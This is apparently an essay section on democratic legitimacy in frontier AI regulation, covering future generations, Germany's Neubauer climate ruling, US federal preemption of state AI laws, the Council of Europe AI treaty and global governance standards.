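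One argument for protecting future people by principle is that they have no vote. Majority rule is fair to people who are outvoted because they had an equal say, but future people have no say at all. If a law could leave them permanently worse off, the present majority cannot justify it to them by pointing to a fair vote, so something other than voting has to restrain the majority.

Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that future people's lack of a vote exposes the limits of treating democracy as a way of adding up interests. At some point, he argues, we must instead treat voting as a way of finding the right answer. Proxies could also represent future generations, a possibility that Arrhenius mentions but does not pursue in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*.

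Proxies for future generations exist, but they have little power. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't block a law. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and never replaced him when his term ended. A proxy with a veto would be more effective, but someone would have to choose her, and she would have to guess what people in 2100 will want, which might be protection from AI or the medicines it could have produced.

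The argument from representation is also harder to apply to extinction, because people who never exist cannot complain that a catastrophe prevented their birth. The people whom extinction would kill have the clearest complaint against it. Future people have a more straightforward complaint if they are born into a society where an AI system, or the company that controls it, has permanently taken power. The argument therefore supports clause (d), which keeps humans in control, better than it supports a particular figure in clause (c).

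### What the German court decided about climate change

Germany's 2021 ruling on emission limits after 2030 also concerned what one generation's legislature may leave for the next. The case is usually called *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 (Bodle and Sina 2021, *The German Federal Constitutional Court's Decision on the Climate Change Act*). It set yearly emission amounts only until then.

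Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations, and the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges can enforce this duty. Parliament had given the duty definite content by adopting the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. That goal limits how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit. The government's expert council on the environment had estimated Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, and the Act would have let the country use nearly all of it by 2030.

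Later parliaments would then have to cut emissions drastically, which would mean restricting almost every kind of freedom, since almost everything people do still causes emissions. The Act therefore already threatened the future freedom of the complainants, some of whom were very young. Clean Energy Wire's *German top court finds key climate legislation insufficient* quotes the court's statement that the Act would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030".

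The court found the Act unconstitutional only because it lacked sufficient rules on reductions from 2031 onwards. It rejected the other complaints, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). It left the 55 per cent target in place and did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change itself. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to add the missing rules and let it choose the figures and measures. Within months, parliament went further than the order required, raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent and bringing the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

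International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have brought a new case because they think later changes to the Act violate the standard set by the 2021 ruling.

The ruling helped young people in Germany but did much less for people abroad and the unborn. Some complainants lived in Nepal and Bangladesh, but the court found violations only of the rights of people in Germany (*Order of the Federal Constitutional Court*). It was protecting people from future German restrictions on their freedom, which would not apply in those countries. This reasoning is close to the all-subjected principle. The court also held that people who are not yet born have no fundamental rights of their own, although the state has a duty towards them.

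### Why AI has no carbon budget

Article 20a concerns the environment, so an AI case would probably have to rely on other rights, such as the right to life. A larger obstacle is that *Neubauer* depended on an emissions budget. Clean Energy Wire's *Constitutional court declines to accept climate cases against state legislatures* reports that in 2022 the court refused to hear eleven complaints about the climate laws of individual German states. The complainants again argued that delay threatened their future freedom, but the court found that no state had even a rough emissions budget of its own to exceed.

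A legislature could invent a budget for AI risk, for example by deciding that the chance of a catastrophe over the next century must not exceed 1 in 100. Eight companies at the limit in clause (c), with independent risks, would use up this budget in less than 13 years. But the comparison with carbon is misleading, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere and each tonne leaves less room for later emissions, while a year of AI risk that ends without a catastrophe doesn't make the next year more dangerous. Someone living in 2040 therefore has good reason to complain about the danger in 2040, but not about people in 2030 using up her share.

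Even a real budget does not settle how it should be divided. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* argues that the German court's reasoning cannot determine how much of the remaining carbon each country may emit. Dividing an allowance for AI risk would be harder still, because most countries train no frontier models but all would bear the risk.

The German reasoning applies better where today's decisions do restrict later ones. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. If the model turned out to help novices make pathogens, a later government might have to monitor laboratories, DNA orders and private computers. A court could reasonably ask a legislature that allowed such releases to explain how it would deal with the consequences without severely restricting freedom. The court could order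 the legislature to make a plan, as the German Constitutional Court did in *Neubauer*, but without an equivalent of the carbon budget it could not calculate how many releases were too many.

### Congress and the American states

The boundary problem also arises within countries. California's frontier AI statute covers companies whose models people use across the United States, but only Californians elect the legislature that passed it. Congress can displace state laws, a power called preemption, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme.

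Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. President Trump then told the attorney general, in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the same order, he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

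The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. The White House wrote to a leading Utah state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI, which then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. By late November 2026 neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on that question.

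In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, a rule known as floor preemption. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the next Congress may prefer that version.

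Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Another argument for it is democratic. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, and a company that trains one model for the whole country has to build it for the strictest large state. Californians, about 12 per cent of Americans, could thus choose the rules for everyone. Keith reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote the failed bill, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

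Fiefia argues for state regulation because states acted when Congress did not, and because they can test different laws that Congress can learn from. Congress also represents Americans unequally. Wyoming's 590,000 people elect as many senators as California's 39 million, so a Senate majority may not represent most voters. But people outside a state have no vote for its legislature, which is a greater inequality when the danger is national.

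If Congress enacted clause (c) for the whole country, the voters exposed to the danger would at least have chosen the representatives who set the limit. If it only froze state laws without replacing them, it would use the larger electorate's authority to stop smaller ones from protecting themselves, though voters could still punish members of Congress for that. An executive order has less democratic support, because the president, without asking Congress to pass a law, would be trying to override laws that state legislatures had passed.

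Floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum standard and states may set stricter ones, is a compromise that still lets one state's legislature affect people who have no vote in it. If Congress set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 and California set one of 1 in 100,000, national companies would probably follow California's. That would make other Americans safer, but it might also delay a treatment they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective, which can be unclear. For example, a state law that makes companies publish their security tests gives the public more information, but it may also help thieves.

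### What the European treaty fixes

A treaty could set the limit on harm to outsiders that Goodin considered, and could also address the lawyer's worry in the first section that countries will relax their figures to attract companies. The first binding international treaty on AI does neither in any detail.

The Council of Europe (2024), which established the European Court of Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty sets out principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, accountability and reliability, but leaves most decisions to each state.

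| Subject | What the treaty requires | What each state decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities | Apply the treaty | How to put its principles into domestic law |
| AI companies | Address the risks they create | Whether to apply the treaty's principles to them or use "other appropriate measures" |
| Risk | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate it, taking account of severity and probability | How much risk is acceptable |
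| Bans | Assess whether certain uses need one | Whether to ban anything |
| National security | Respect international law and democratic institutions | Whether to apply the treaty at all |

The treaty allows a state to pass the test bill but doesn't require any of its clauses. Clause (d) is mostly outside the treaty's scope, because the treaty excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Until something went wrong, the treaty might therefore not cover a company that let an AI system train its successor in a private data centre.

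The treaty is also looser on companies than some of its supporters wanted. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) says it always held that the treaty should cover private actors. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The declarations appear in the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

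Every party has to accept an amendment to the treaty before it takes effect, so one government could block a common risk threshold. Any party can also withdraw at about three months' notice. A federal state may reserve the right to respect its own division of powers between central and state governments. If the United States joined on those terms, the treaty would bind the federal government, but on matters the states control, the federal government would only have to encourage them to comply.

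The treaty is not yet in force. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh describes the treaty as "expressive hard law". It is binding in form, but for now it mainly lets governments show their support for AI regulation based on human rights. A signatory is legally obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but this is a weak restraint on a state that wants a looser risk limit, because the treaty sets no risk limit.

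Members of the European Parliament want to use the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a model for an AI treaty. It forbids most of its parties to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections. But it recognises five states as nuclear powers, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A similar AI treaty might let the countries that already have frontier models keep them and forbid all others to build any. That could reduce the danger but leave most of the world with even less control over it.

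### Democratic standards without a global electorate

Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair. When they wrote, much of AI regulation consisted of non-binding ethics guidelines from transnational bodies. They set three conditions for a theory of such governance. It should consider democratic values, political bodies and collective decision-making. It should cover how AI's benefits and burdens are distributed as well as how systems treat individuals. Its mechanisms should be part of a range of basic institutions, not just rules about the technology.

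Such a theory has to cover distribution, so a treaty that protected everyone from catastrophe could still count as unfair if a few countries kept all the profits. But Erman and Furendal present only a framework for such theories, so they do not say how many votes Kenya should have on clause (c).

A common objection is that no global electorate exists to cast those votes. People across the world share no parties, parliament or public debate, and many live under governments they cannot remove. Dahl argued in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999) that international bodies are better described as systems of bargaining among officials than as democracies. A government's consent to a treaty therefore doesn't show that its people have consented.

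Counting states also gives very different results from counting people. The European treaty would come into force if the EU, San Marino, Liechtenstein, Andorra and Iceland ratified it, although those four states together have fewer than 600,000 inhabitants. It would not come into force if the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel ratified it in place of those four, because none of them is a member of the Council of Europe. A world vote that counted people equally would have the opposite problem, because India and China together would have about a third of the votes, and the Chinese government does not let its citizens campaign freely.

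The objection is strong against a world parliament but weaker against more modest standards. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state planning a project such as a nuclear power station must notify neighbours that the project could seriously harm, let the public there comment and take the comments into account. The neighbours do not get a vote. A similar rule for frontier AI could require a country to publish its risk threshold and the estimates behind it, and to answer objections from abroad before a large training run. Details that could help someone steal or misuse the model would have to stay secret. The legislature of the country where the company trained the model would still choose the limit, and the Kenyan farmer could object to that limit but could not vote the legislators out.
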